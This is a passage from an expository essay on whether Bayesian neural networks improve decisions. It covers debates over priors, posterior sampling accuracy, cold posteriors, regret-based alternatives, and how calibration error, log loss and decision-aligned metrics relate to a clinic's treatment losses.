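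1. Large networks can fit training data that include deliberately wrong labels. If we add a few new scans with wrong diagnoses to the clinic's records, some weight setting will fit the whole collection perfectly. This "bad" setting is right about every old scan and wrong about the new ones.
2. A "good" setting that is right about all the scans, old and new, gives the clinic's original records the same likelihood as the bad one.
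3. If the prior gives the two settings similar probabilities, so does the posterior. A larger set of records does not help, because another bad setting will fit those records too. The posterior therefore never becomes confident about a new scan.

Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic", and they suspect that the standard Gaussian prior is one. Training moves a network's weights only slightly from their random starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong, so good and bad settings are probably close together, and a Gaussian distribution gives nearby points similar probabilities. They describe this argument as speculation, and they acknowledge that Bayesian networks make sensible predictions in practice. They suggest this may be because the approximations in use are far from the true posterior.

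Wilson replies that the ability to fit random labels shows only which functions a network can represent, not how probable they are. Their probability depends on both the network's design and the distribution over its weights. Even a vague distribution over the weights of an image network makes some functions over images much more probable than others.

This answers the formal argument well, because the average depends on the total probability of the good settings, which we cannot work out by comparing one good setting with one bad one. If there are 99 good settings for every bad one, all equally probable, the posterior puts 99% of its weight on the right diagnosis of the new scan. Wilson expects good settings to have most of the probability because networks that generalise well tend to be in wide, flat regions of the training loss, which take up much more volume than other regions. Whether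 good settings do have most of it for a particular network and task is an empirical question, and Gelada and Buckman say that advocates of Bayesian neural networks have to supply the evidence.

Wilson also argues that averaging over the weights is the essential feature of the Bayesian approach, and that the prior matters less. Every method makes imperfect assumptions, and a single network ignores the uncertainty about its weights. That may be a good reason to try averaging, but the theorem's guarantee holds only for the true prior. Averaging can also make a poor prior more harmful. Wilson notes that a completely flat prior does not affect which single network fits best, but it can greatly affect the average.

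Experiments on priors have given mixed results. Wenzel and colleagues sampled untrained networks from the standard Gaussian prior and applied them to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten object classes. A typical network gave most of its probability to the same few classes for every photograph, which does not match what people believe about photographs.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that the shape of the prior made little difference to how accurately a Bayesian neural network told positive film reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior. Every width of the Gaussian prior they tried gave better results than a single network.

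At Dagstuhl, a panel debated the motion that researchers can build subjective priors for neural networks that they actually believe in. Supporters said it may be easier to state beliefs about functions than about weights, and that experts in a field can help state them. They thought this most important for inputs unlike the training data, where the prior has the most influence. Opponents replied that individual weights don't necessarily mean anything, and that no universal theory explains why Bayesian methods work in all cases. The panel concluded that the question needs more research.

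### How accurately can anyone compute the posterior?

Izmailov and colleagues tried to compute a posterior as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampler that uses the full dataset, on 512 specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, they ran three independent chains (sequences of samples, each from its own random start) and kept 240 samples from each. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data in ordinary training, whereas Wenzel and colleagues trained their single network for the same task with 200 passes.

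The table shows results on ordinary test images and on images corrupted with, for example, noise or blur. The last column gives the share of ordinary test images for which each method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) |
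| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

On ordinary images, the most accurate posterior gave the best predictions, as we would hope from the theorem. It beat a single network by about 6 percentage points, but it beat the ensemble by only about 1.

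The single network's accuracy is low for this task, partly because Izmailov and colleagues trained it without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped and shifted copies of the training images. Wenzel and colleagues trained a similar single network with augmentation and about 9,000 more images, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. A clinic choosing a method would also want a comparison with that network.

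On corrupted images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did slightly worse than the single network and much worse than the approximations that need less compute. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On pixelated images, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44% and the single network's was 69%.

They explain the failure with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black, with the value zero. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights for these pixels have no effect on its predictions for the training data. Their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values there. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, those random weights change the prediction. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls the unused weights to zero, so the corners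 don't affect the single network's predictions. The same problem arises whenever some weighted combination of the inputs is constant in the training data. With one network design and one choice of prior, the Bayesian network was no more accurate than guessing on images with added fog, while a deep ensemble was still over 90% accurate.

A clinic could have this problem if its old scanner left the corners of each image black and its new one prints a bright label there.

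The theorem covers unfamiliar inputs, since its proof works for any *x*. The failure comes from the prior, which makes it quite likely that the corner pixels strongly influence the label, when in reality they have no influence. A new prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training images never vary gave better results on shifted data. Computing the posterior more accurately would not have helped, because the exact posterior also leaves the unused weights at their prior.

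### Did the sampler cover the posterior?

In the LessWrong post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq disputes that Izmailov and colleagues sampled the true posterior. His objection concerns R-hat, a standard diagnostic that compares the variation among samples from all chains with the variation within each chain. A value near 1 means that the chains cover the same range of values.

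R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Most R-hat values for the weights were also small, but some were very large. Bushnaq argues that convergence should be judged on the weights, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. He thinks the sampler probably jumped between regions of weight space too quickly and spent too little time in the large ones, which contain the simpler functions that generalise well.

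However, disagreement between chains in the weights is weak evidence of this. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so chains can be in different copies of the same region. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also found good mixing in the outputs and weaker mixing in the weights, and attributes this partly to such symmetries. Bushnaq also writes that the sampled networks generalised worse than ordinary ones, but this is true only for the corrupted images. The unused corner weights can explain at least part of that result, even if the sampler has no fault.

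Even so, nobody can rule out that the chains missed an important region, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that samplers that save computation by using a small part of the data at each step also have no theoretical guarantee of covering the whole posterior. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), measures of uncertainty stopped changing after about 10 to 20 chains. This is encouraging for sampling in general, but Izmailov and colleagues ran only three chains, on a different network. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue in favour of sampling, still list sufficient exploration of the posterior as one of two core problems for the field.

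### Cold posteriors

A different experiment suggests that the exact posterior may not be worth computing accurately. Wenzel and colleagues introduced a temperature *T* that sharpens or flattens the posterior:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights. Setting *T* to 1/10 has the same effect on the likelihood as counting every training example ten times. As *T* approaches zero, only the best-fitting weights remain.

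Cooling can change decisions. In the example with networks A and B, setting *T* to 1/2 raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.84 and lowers the averaged risk from 12% to 7%, so the clinic no longer treats the patient.

If all the theorem's premises held, *T* = 1 would be best on average. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy and log loss both improved greatly at temperatures below 1/10, and that the ordinary posterior did worse than a single network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. They noted that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at *T* = 1. Since their sampler had passed several tests, including the one on artificial data, they suspected the prior.

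Other researchers have since offered several explanations:

- **Data augmentation.** Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. Flipped and shifted copies give the network extra information that the likelihood does not count properly, so a sharper posterior may be justified. But Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite a 2022 study in which the effect persisted even when the model treated augmentation in a principled way.
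- **Curation.** Dataset builders filter and clean their images, which the likelihood also ignores. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this explains only part of the effect.
- **Several causes at once.** *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone.
- **Underfitting.** *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely.

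Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood. Two results make me-too agreement with this difficult.

On film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling helped, while Izmailov and colleagues found that *T* = 1 was best for the same network design. Neither study used augmentation. They used different samplers and prior variances (1 and 1/40, respectively), so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these differences matters.

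Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out augmentation and tested seven approximation methods on three image datasets, with four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The method mattered much more than the shape of the prior, which made hardly any difference. Cooling helped variational inference a lot, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, and mattered less for groups of networks that training keeps apart from one another. The variational methods were also the least accurate at their best temperatures. The experiments were small, with three runs per setting and limited tuning, but they suggest that cooling partly corrects errors in the approximation. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first and then tuning the temperature on held-out data.

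The effect also appears when performance is measured by reward. Van der Vaart and colleagues ran Bayesian deep Q-learning on four simplified Atari games, again without augmentation, with 50 runs per setting. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on the game for which they had tuned the method at *T* = 1. On a task designed to reward exploration, several networks trained to their best-fitting weights did better than samples from the posterior. A prior with heavier tails than the Gaussian improved the scores. A practitioner who tunes the temperature may well make better decisions, but the theorem no longer applies to them.

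### Is the average over the prior the right goal?

The theorem guarantees a good result on average over many worlds drawn from the prior, but the clinic has one set of patients in one world. In the example with networks A and B, the averaged forecast led to the worse action in 70% of worlds. A committed Bayesian would reply that the prior describes the clinic's uncertainty about which world it is in, so the average is the clinic's expected loss.

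At Dagstuhl, Daniel Roy objected that people who model complex data necessarily fall short of the standard this reply requires, because they cannot write down a model and prior they really believe. Fortuin and colleagues record that he proposed controlling regret instead, which is the difference between the losses from one's own actions and the losses that another policy in a chosen set would have produced.

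Roy's example is an algorithm called exponential weights. Suppose the clinic has *K* policies, such as "follow network 1" or "treat everyone". It gives each policy *k* a weight *v*<sub>k</sub>, picks one at random in proportion to the weights, and updates all the weights when it learns the patient's true condition:

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k\,\exp(-\eta\,\ell_k)$$

Here ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the loss that policy *k* would have produced for this patient, and η controls how quickly the weights change. If the loss is the log loss and η = 1, the exponential is the probability that policy *k* gave to the actual outcome, and the update is Bayes' rule. Other losses give a generalised posterior over the policies. The update therefore has both a Bayesian justification and one based on regret, and the latter does not require a true model or a true prior.

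For losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound says that with a suitable η the expected regret per patient, compared with the best policy in the set, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}$$

after *n* patients. The clinic's losses go up to 9, so with 10 policies and 10,000 patients the bound is about 0.10 units per patient. That is half the 0.20 that was at stake for a patient with a true risk of 12%, and the bound is looser for smaller clinics.

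The guarantee is that the clinic will do nearly as well as the best policy in the set, which doesn't help much if every policy in the set is poor. The clinic must also find out whether each patient was ill, including those it treated, or it cannot work out the other policies' losses. And the bound assumes that the clinic keeps updating its weights, so it does not apply to a network that someone trained once and then left unchanged.

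### The debate about large models

Another debate at Dagstuhl considered the motion that Bayes' theorem is broken for making predictions with large models. Supporters argued that the theorem concerns beliefs about things in the world, and that a network's weights are not such things. They also argued that exact computation is often infeasible, priors are frequently wrong, and simpler methods need less computation. Opponents answered that the theorem applies to models of any size and that the problems come from how people implement it. They conceded that the benefits of Bayesian methods may shrink as datasets grow, but expected them to remain when adapting a large pre-trained model with a small dataset. The participants did not reach a consensus.

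The other debate was on the motion that Bayesian methods are useless if they cannot scale to large language models. Supporters thought that the methods would otherwise lose their relevance. Opponents pointed to small datasets, scientific experiments and clinical trials, and suggested that language models could serve as priors.

In a talk, Laurence Aitchison gave a reason to expect gains mainly in the later stages of training. He argued that when a model is trained on each example only once, as can happen in pre-training, overfitting is not a concern, so ordinary training is already equivalent to Bayesian averaging. This argument does not apply to fine-tuning on a small dataset, where overfitting is a concern.

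Sommer and Rügamer cite one experiment of this kind, which sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. The sampled model was better than the ordinary one at recognising unfamiliar inputs, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 against 0.80, but its loss on English text was slightly worse, at 4.40 against 4.20. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what someone does with the model's output, so participants at Dagstuhl wanted future benchmarks to test decisions.

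The theorem cannot settle these disagreements, because nobody has the exact posterior of a large network or knows the true prior. Even if the clinic had both, the theorem would guarantee only that averaging over weights does no worse on average than the alternatives. The clinic can find out whether a particular approximate network reduces its losses only by measuring them on patients whose outcomes it knows.

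## What calibration and scoring rules say about decisions

Few studies of uncertainty in machine learning measure what a decision maker gains or loses. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, observe that benchmarks mostly report accuracy, calibration error and scores such as log loss. A clinic choosing between a Bayesian network and a single network needs to know whether better results on these measures mean lower losses from its decisions.

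### Calibration error, log loss and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 30% of the patients with a forecast of 0.3 are ill. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the forecasts into *m* bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its patients who were ill:

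$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{m} n_b\,\left|s_b-r_b\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of patients, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number in bin *b*, *s*<sub>b</sub> is the average forecast in that bin, and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the share of patients in that bin who were ill.

Log loss and the Brier score need no bins. Each gives every patient a penalty and averages the penalties. If *f* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, then

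$$\text{Log loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln f_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-f_i)\big],\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2$$

For a forecast of 0.05, the log loss is 3.00 if the patient is ill and 0.05 if the patient is healthy. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.90 and 0.0025. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

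ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and it can be zero for a harmful model. Suppose the bins are 0.2 wide. Half of the patients get a forecast of 0.05 and have a true risk of 0.15, and the other half get 0.15 and have a true risk of 0.05. All the forecasts fall into the same bin, where the average forecast and the share of ill patients are both 0.10, so the ECE is zero. But a clinic with a treatment threshold of 0.1 treats the wrong half. Its average loss is 1.15 units per patient, compared with 0.65 if it treated the other half.

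Narrower bins would expose this error, but no set of bins is reliable for every model. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, cite a 2019 proof that for any set of bins, some model's estimated calibration error is wrong by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a popular way to recalibrate a trained network. It works on the logit, the raw score *z* that the network converts into a probability, and has five steps:

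1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled cases that it did not train on, and record the logit for each.
3. Divide every logit by a positive number *T*, the temperature, and convert the result into a probability: *f*<sub>T</sub> = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z/T</sup>). With more than two classes, divide all the logits by the same *T* before the usual conversion.
4. Choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on these cases.
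5. Use the same *T* for every new case.

A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. This temperature changes only the network's output, unlike the temperature of a cold posterior, which changes the distribution over the weights.

Suppose an overconfident network predicts a risk of 0.05 for patients whose true risk is 0.12, and 0.95 for patients whose true risk is 0.88. The predicted logits are −2.94 and 2.94, and the logits of the true risks are −1.99 and 1.99. Dividing the predicted logits by a temperature of 1.48 corrects both groups. With the corrected predictions, the clinic treats the patients at 0.12 and saves 0.20 units on each.

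The clinic could have had the same result without changing any forecast. Temperature scaling keeps patients in the same order of risk, so acting on the scaled forecasts at a threshold *t* is the same as acting on the original forecasts at

$$t'=\frac{1}{1+\big(\tfrac{1-t}{t}\big)^{T}}$$

For *t* = 0.1 and *T* = 1.48, the new threshold is about 0.037. For *t* = 0.5 it is still 0.5, so temperature scaling never changes a treat-or-not decision when the two errors are equally harmful. Averaging over weights can change how patients rank by risk, which temperature scaling cannot do. If a Bayesian network's only advantage is less extreme forecasts, a single network with a fitted temperature may do as well with far less computation.

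### A calibrated model that costs twice as much

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Suppose that 20% of the clinic's patients are ill and it can choose between two models. The constant model gives every patient a probability of 0.20. The two-group model gives 0.05 to the low-risk half of patients, whose true rate of illness is 0.02, and 0.30 to the high-risk half, whose true rate is 0.38.

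| | Constant model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| Clinic's loss per patient | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated. Its forecast of 0.20 is above the clinic's treatment threshold, so the clinic treats everyone and loses 1 unit on each of the 80% who are healthy, an average of 0.80 per patient. The two-group model's forecasts are wrong for both halves of the patients, but they lead the clinic to treat only the high-risk half. The average loss is 0.62 in that half and 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 in the untreated low-risk half, or 0.40 overall. Recalibrating the forecasts to 0.02 and 0.38 would reduce the calibration error to zero but leave the loss unchanged, because neither forecast would cross the threshold.

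The Brier score gets the order right because it also depends on how well a model separates patients. For a group with forecast *f* and true rate *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$(f-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The (*f* − *q*)² term is the miscalibration, and it averages 0.004 for the two-group model. The remaining term measures how mixed the outcomes are within a group, and it averages 0.128. For the constant model, the two terms are 0 and 0.160.

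Perfect calibration guarantees only that people who act on the forecasts could not have done better with those same forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates a result from the 1990s that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has swap regret. Swap regret is the amount a decision maker could have gained, looking back, by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. With the constant model, the clinic has no swap regret, because it could only have replaced "treat everyone" with "treat no one", which would have cost 1.80 instead of 0.80. The comparison does not include what the clinic could have done with a better model.

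### A proper score is an average over cost thresholds

Proper scores are more closely related to decisions. If we rescale the clinic's two error costs so that they add up to 1, a false positive costs *t*, the treatment threshold, and a missed case costs 1 − *t*. The loss from acting on a forecast *f* is then

$$L_t(f,y)=\begin{cases}1-t & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } f\le t\\ t & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } f>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

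Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of these losses over all possible thresholds:

$$S(f,y)=\int_0^1 L_t(f,y)\,w(t)\,dt$$

The weight *w*(*t*) expresses how much the score counts users with threshold *t*. For log loss it is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which we can check. If the patient is ill, a user loses 1 − *t* whenever the threshold is at or above the forecast, so the integral is

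$$\int_f^1 (1-t)\,\frac{1}{t(1-t)}\,dt=\int_f^1\frac{dt}{t}=-\ln f$$

This is the log loss for an ill patient, and the same steps give −ln(1 − *f*) for a healthy one. With a constant weight of 2, the integrals are (1 − *f*)² and *f*², the Brier scores for an ill and a healthy patient. Schneider and colleagues credit these weights to a 2005 paper by Buja, Stuetzle and Shen.

| Score | Weight *w*(*t*) | At *t* = 0.01 | At *t* = 0.1 | At *t* = 0.5 |
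|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error rate (1 − accuracy) | a single spike at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | all of the weight |

The formula explains why the two-group model did better on both proper scores. For thresholds below 0.05 or above 0.30, the two models lead to the same action for everyone. Between 0.05 and 0.20, the two-group model spares the low-risk half a treatment that is not worthwhile for them. Between 0.20 and 0.30, it leads to treatment for the high-risk half, whom the constant model would leave untreated. The two-group model is therefore at least as good at every threshold, so it does at least as well on every proper score. Adding up its gains across thresholds with a weight of 2 gives 0.029, the difference between the Brier scores.

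When each model is better at some thresholds, the one with the better score can be worse for a particular user. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of the events happen and a forecaster who always announces 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, while always announcing the base rate of 0.5 gets 0.25. But a user with a threshold of 0.1 earns 0.3 per round by following the forecaster and 0.4 by acting on the base rate. With our clinic's costs, following the forecaster would lose 1.00 per patient, because one patient in ten is ill and goes untreated, while treating everyone would lose 0.50. The paper proves that the same problem exists for every bounded proper score, so beating the base rate on one such score never guarantees that all users benefit.

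Log loss is unbounded and would have given this forecaster an infinite penalty. But it has the opposite problem of giving great weight to thresholds that few people have. Lowering the forecast for an ill patient from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the patient's log loss by 2.3. This changes the treatment decision only if a missed case is between about 1,000 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging over a network's weights tends to soften extreme forecasts, so a Bayesian network can have a clearly better log loss than a single network and still lead to the same treatments.

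### Which metrics rank models as a decision maker would?

Schneider and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test for any metric. They start with a family of decisions, such as all treat-or-not choices, whose members differ in a parameter θ (here the threshold). A metric *M* is *decision-aligned* with the family if some set of weights π exists for which

$$h_{y}\big(M(f,y)\big)=\int -U_\theta(f,y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

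for all forecasts *f*. *U*<sub>θ</sub> is the utility of acting on the forecasts, and *h*<sub>y</sub> is a strictly increasing function that may depend on the outcomes *y*. Put simply, the metric must rank any two models in the same order as their average utility, and two models that tie on the metric must also tie on utility.

Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy pass this test for treat-or-not choices, with the weights in the table above. ECE fails for any weights. Suppose one of two patients is ill and both forecasts fall into a bin that runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Raising one patient's forecast from 0.45 to 0.55 increases ECE from 0 to 0.05 if the other patient's forecast is 0.55, but reduces it from 0.05 to 0 if the other forecast is 0.45. A weighted average of the clinic's losses would change by the same amount in both cases, because the clinic's loss on one patient does not depend on its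 forecast for another.

The same argument rules out three other common metrics. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. The area under the retention curve summarizes the error rate as a model hands over its least certain cases. Error detection measures how well the model's uncertainty separates its wrong predictions from its right ones.

Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven metrics they examined is aligned with choosing the top *k* cases. For example, suppose the clinic offers ten free appointments to the ten patients with the highest forecasts. The proof uses the case where nobody in the data is ill. Every choice of ten patients then finds no ill people, so all models have the same utility, but their log losses, Brier scores and calibration errors can still differ.

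They also study models that predict a number and a variance, where the user can either act on the prediction or abstain and take a fixed penalty. Log loss is aligned with this family of decision problems only if the variances and penalties all exceed some positive minimum. Even then, it gives the most weight to users whose penalty for abstaining is almost zero. The mean squared error corresponds to a penalty so high that nobody abstains.

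Schneider and colleagues call the weights that common scores place on decision thresholds "pathological". That seems fair for log loss and accuracy but harsh for the Brier score, which weights every threshold equally. Equal weighting is a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the users.

#### Prior-weighted utility metrics

They instead propose choosing the weights openly and using the weighted average of the losses as the metric, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric. For treat-or-not choices, the weights follow a Beta(2, 10) distribution over thresholds, which peaks at 0.1. Its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles correspond to a missed case being 29, 5.8 and 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For the top-*k* choice, the weights peak at selecting 1% of the cases. These metrics are proper scores and pass the alignment test by construction.

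To see whether this matters in practice, Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on five public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and ten on five datasets with numerical outcomes. The models included logistic regression, random forests, an ordinary neural network, several transformer networks and a deep ensemble of five. They used Kendall's τ to compare each metric's ranking of the ten models with the ranking by utility. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

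The table gives the median τ over 100 repetitions for treat-or-not choices.

| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushroom | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The new metric was best on every dataset, but this test favours it because Schneider and colleagues drew the users' thresholds from the same Beta(2, 10) distribution that defines the metric. Even with that advantage, it beat log loss by only 0.07 to 0.15. They also moved the peak of the users' thresholds to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the metric. It remained among the best aligned, though slightly less so at 0.5 and 0.9.

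On the other tasks, the differences were larger and less consistent. When users abstained on uncertain numerical predictions, log loss had a τ between −0.48 and 0.81, depending on the dataset, and the matching new metric had one between 0.33 and 0.92. When users picked the top cases on yes-or-no data, the new metric had a τ of 1.00 on the mushroom data, compared with −0.24 for log loss. But it was best on only three of the five datasets, and its τ on the ionosphere data was −0.11. Schneider and colleagues suspect that picking the top 1% is often trivial, since every model then picks only correct cases. On datasets with more than two classes, the Brier score did about as well as the new metric for yes-or-no choices about each class.

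#### Wind power and loans

The three case studies are a harder test because their payoffs come from real markets rather than from the metrics' assumptions. In the first, a Belgian wind farm sells its electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if it delivers more or less than it promised. A published rule sets the bids from the predicted output, its variance and the expected prices, and makes no bid in some hours when the forecast is too uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained the models on data from June to November 2024, computed the payoffs for December, and resampled that month's days 100 times.

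| Metric | Median τ with the payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| First new metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second new metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Schneider and colleagues describe the new metrics as the only ones with a stable positive alignment. Their medians are the highest in the study, but both ranges include zero. A τ of 0.16 means that the metric ordered about 58% of the model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The stronger finding is that, on this month of data, picking a model by log loss or calibration error would have worked no better than picking one at random, and possibly worse.

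The second case study covers credit approval. A default costs the lender 75% of the credit line, and refusing a good customer loses the profit from that loan, so each customer has a different threshold. Averaged over two datasets, the new treat-or-not metric aligned best with the lender's payoff, even though the thresholds in one dataset were far from the assumed ones. In the third case study, a lender spreads a budget of 15,000 over the loans with the highest predicted chance of repayment, and the new top-*k* metric had the second-strongest alignment with the payoff.

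None of the ten models is a Bayesian neural network, so these results do not show whether averaging over weights leads to better decisions. They do weaken a common argument for it. Sommer and Rügamer, for example, cite a better log loss as evidence for sampling over deep ensembles, but a better log loss need not mean a better payoff. Schneider and colleagues recommend that papers on new methods report metrics for at least two kinds of decision, state the weights, and keep log loss and ECE as additional information.

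### Calibration for decision makers

Another line of research redefines calibration so that it provides guarantees for people who use the predictions to make decisions. This work was partly motivated by the difficulty of checking full calibration, which requires that among all cases with the same list of predicted probabilities, each class occurs with exactly its predicted frequency. The amount of data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

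Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore require less. A model has *decision calibration* for a set of loss functions if, for every loss in the set, the average loss that a user computes from the forecasts equals the average loss that the user actually incurs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{Y},\delta(f(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(f(X)))\big]$$

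*Y* is the true outcome, *Ŷ* is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and δ is any rule that is optimal for some loss in the set. Users then know their average loss in advance, and they cannot lower it by following a rule designed for another loss in the set. Both guarantees apply to averages over the population, not to individual patients.

The two-group model's forecasts give the clinic a wrong estimate of its loss. They imply an expected loss of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 per patient in the low-risk half and 0.70 in the high-risk half, or 0.575 on average, but the actual average is 0.40. This error does not make the treatment decisions worse, but it matters to a clinic that has to plan its budget or will not see its patients' outcomes for years.

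Many benchmarks check only *confidence calibration*, which concerns the probability of the most likely class. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the same as decision calibration for users who either name a class or say "I don't know", with every wrong class equally bad. It gives no guarantee to a clinic for which some errors are nine times worse than others. Zhao and colleagues also provide a way to recalibrate a trained model for all users who choose among a limited number of actions. On images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. The data it needs grow only moderately with the number of classes, but according to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), there is no computationally efficient way to check decision calibration in general, even for two actions.

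**U-calibration** is for a forecaster who knows nothing about the users. Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs, compared with always acting on the base rate. If it is zero, no such user would have done better by using the base rate instead of the forecasts. In our example, the constant model always predicts the base rate, and the two-group model is at least as good at every threshold. The two-group model therefore has zero U-calibration error, although its ECE is above zero.

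Ordinary calibration error can be far too strict by this standard. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are ill and each gets a forecast of 0.5, which is perfect calibration. If each forecast then moves by a different tiny amount, upwards for the ill and downwards for the healthy, every forecast value occurs only once, with an outcome of 0 or 1. Without bins, the calibration error jumps to almost 0.5, although no user is worse off. Low calibration error does, however, guarantee low regret for every user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with payoffs between −1 and 1, a user's regret is at most four times the calibration error.

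In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) measure how much a user would gain if each forecast were replaced with the frequency actually observed for it. Their *calibration decision loss* is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.6. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 0.5 gains nothing from recalibration. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 would gain, because without recalibration they take an umbrella on days when the chance of rain is only 20%.

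Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For the two-group model, the upper limit is 0.11, or about 1 unit per patient on the clinic's scale from 0 to 9, but the clinic would gain nothing from recalibration. A small ECE is therefore reassuring, but a moderate one is a poor guide to a particular user's losses.

Hegazy and colleagues concentrate on whether users can trust their own expectations. For a single utility function *u*, let *v* be the utility that a user expects from the forecast. The *utility calibration* error is

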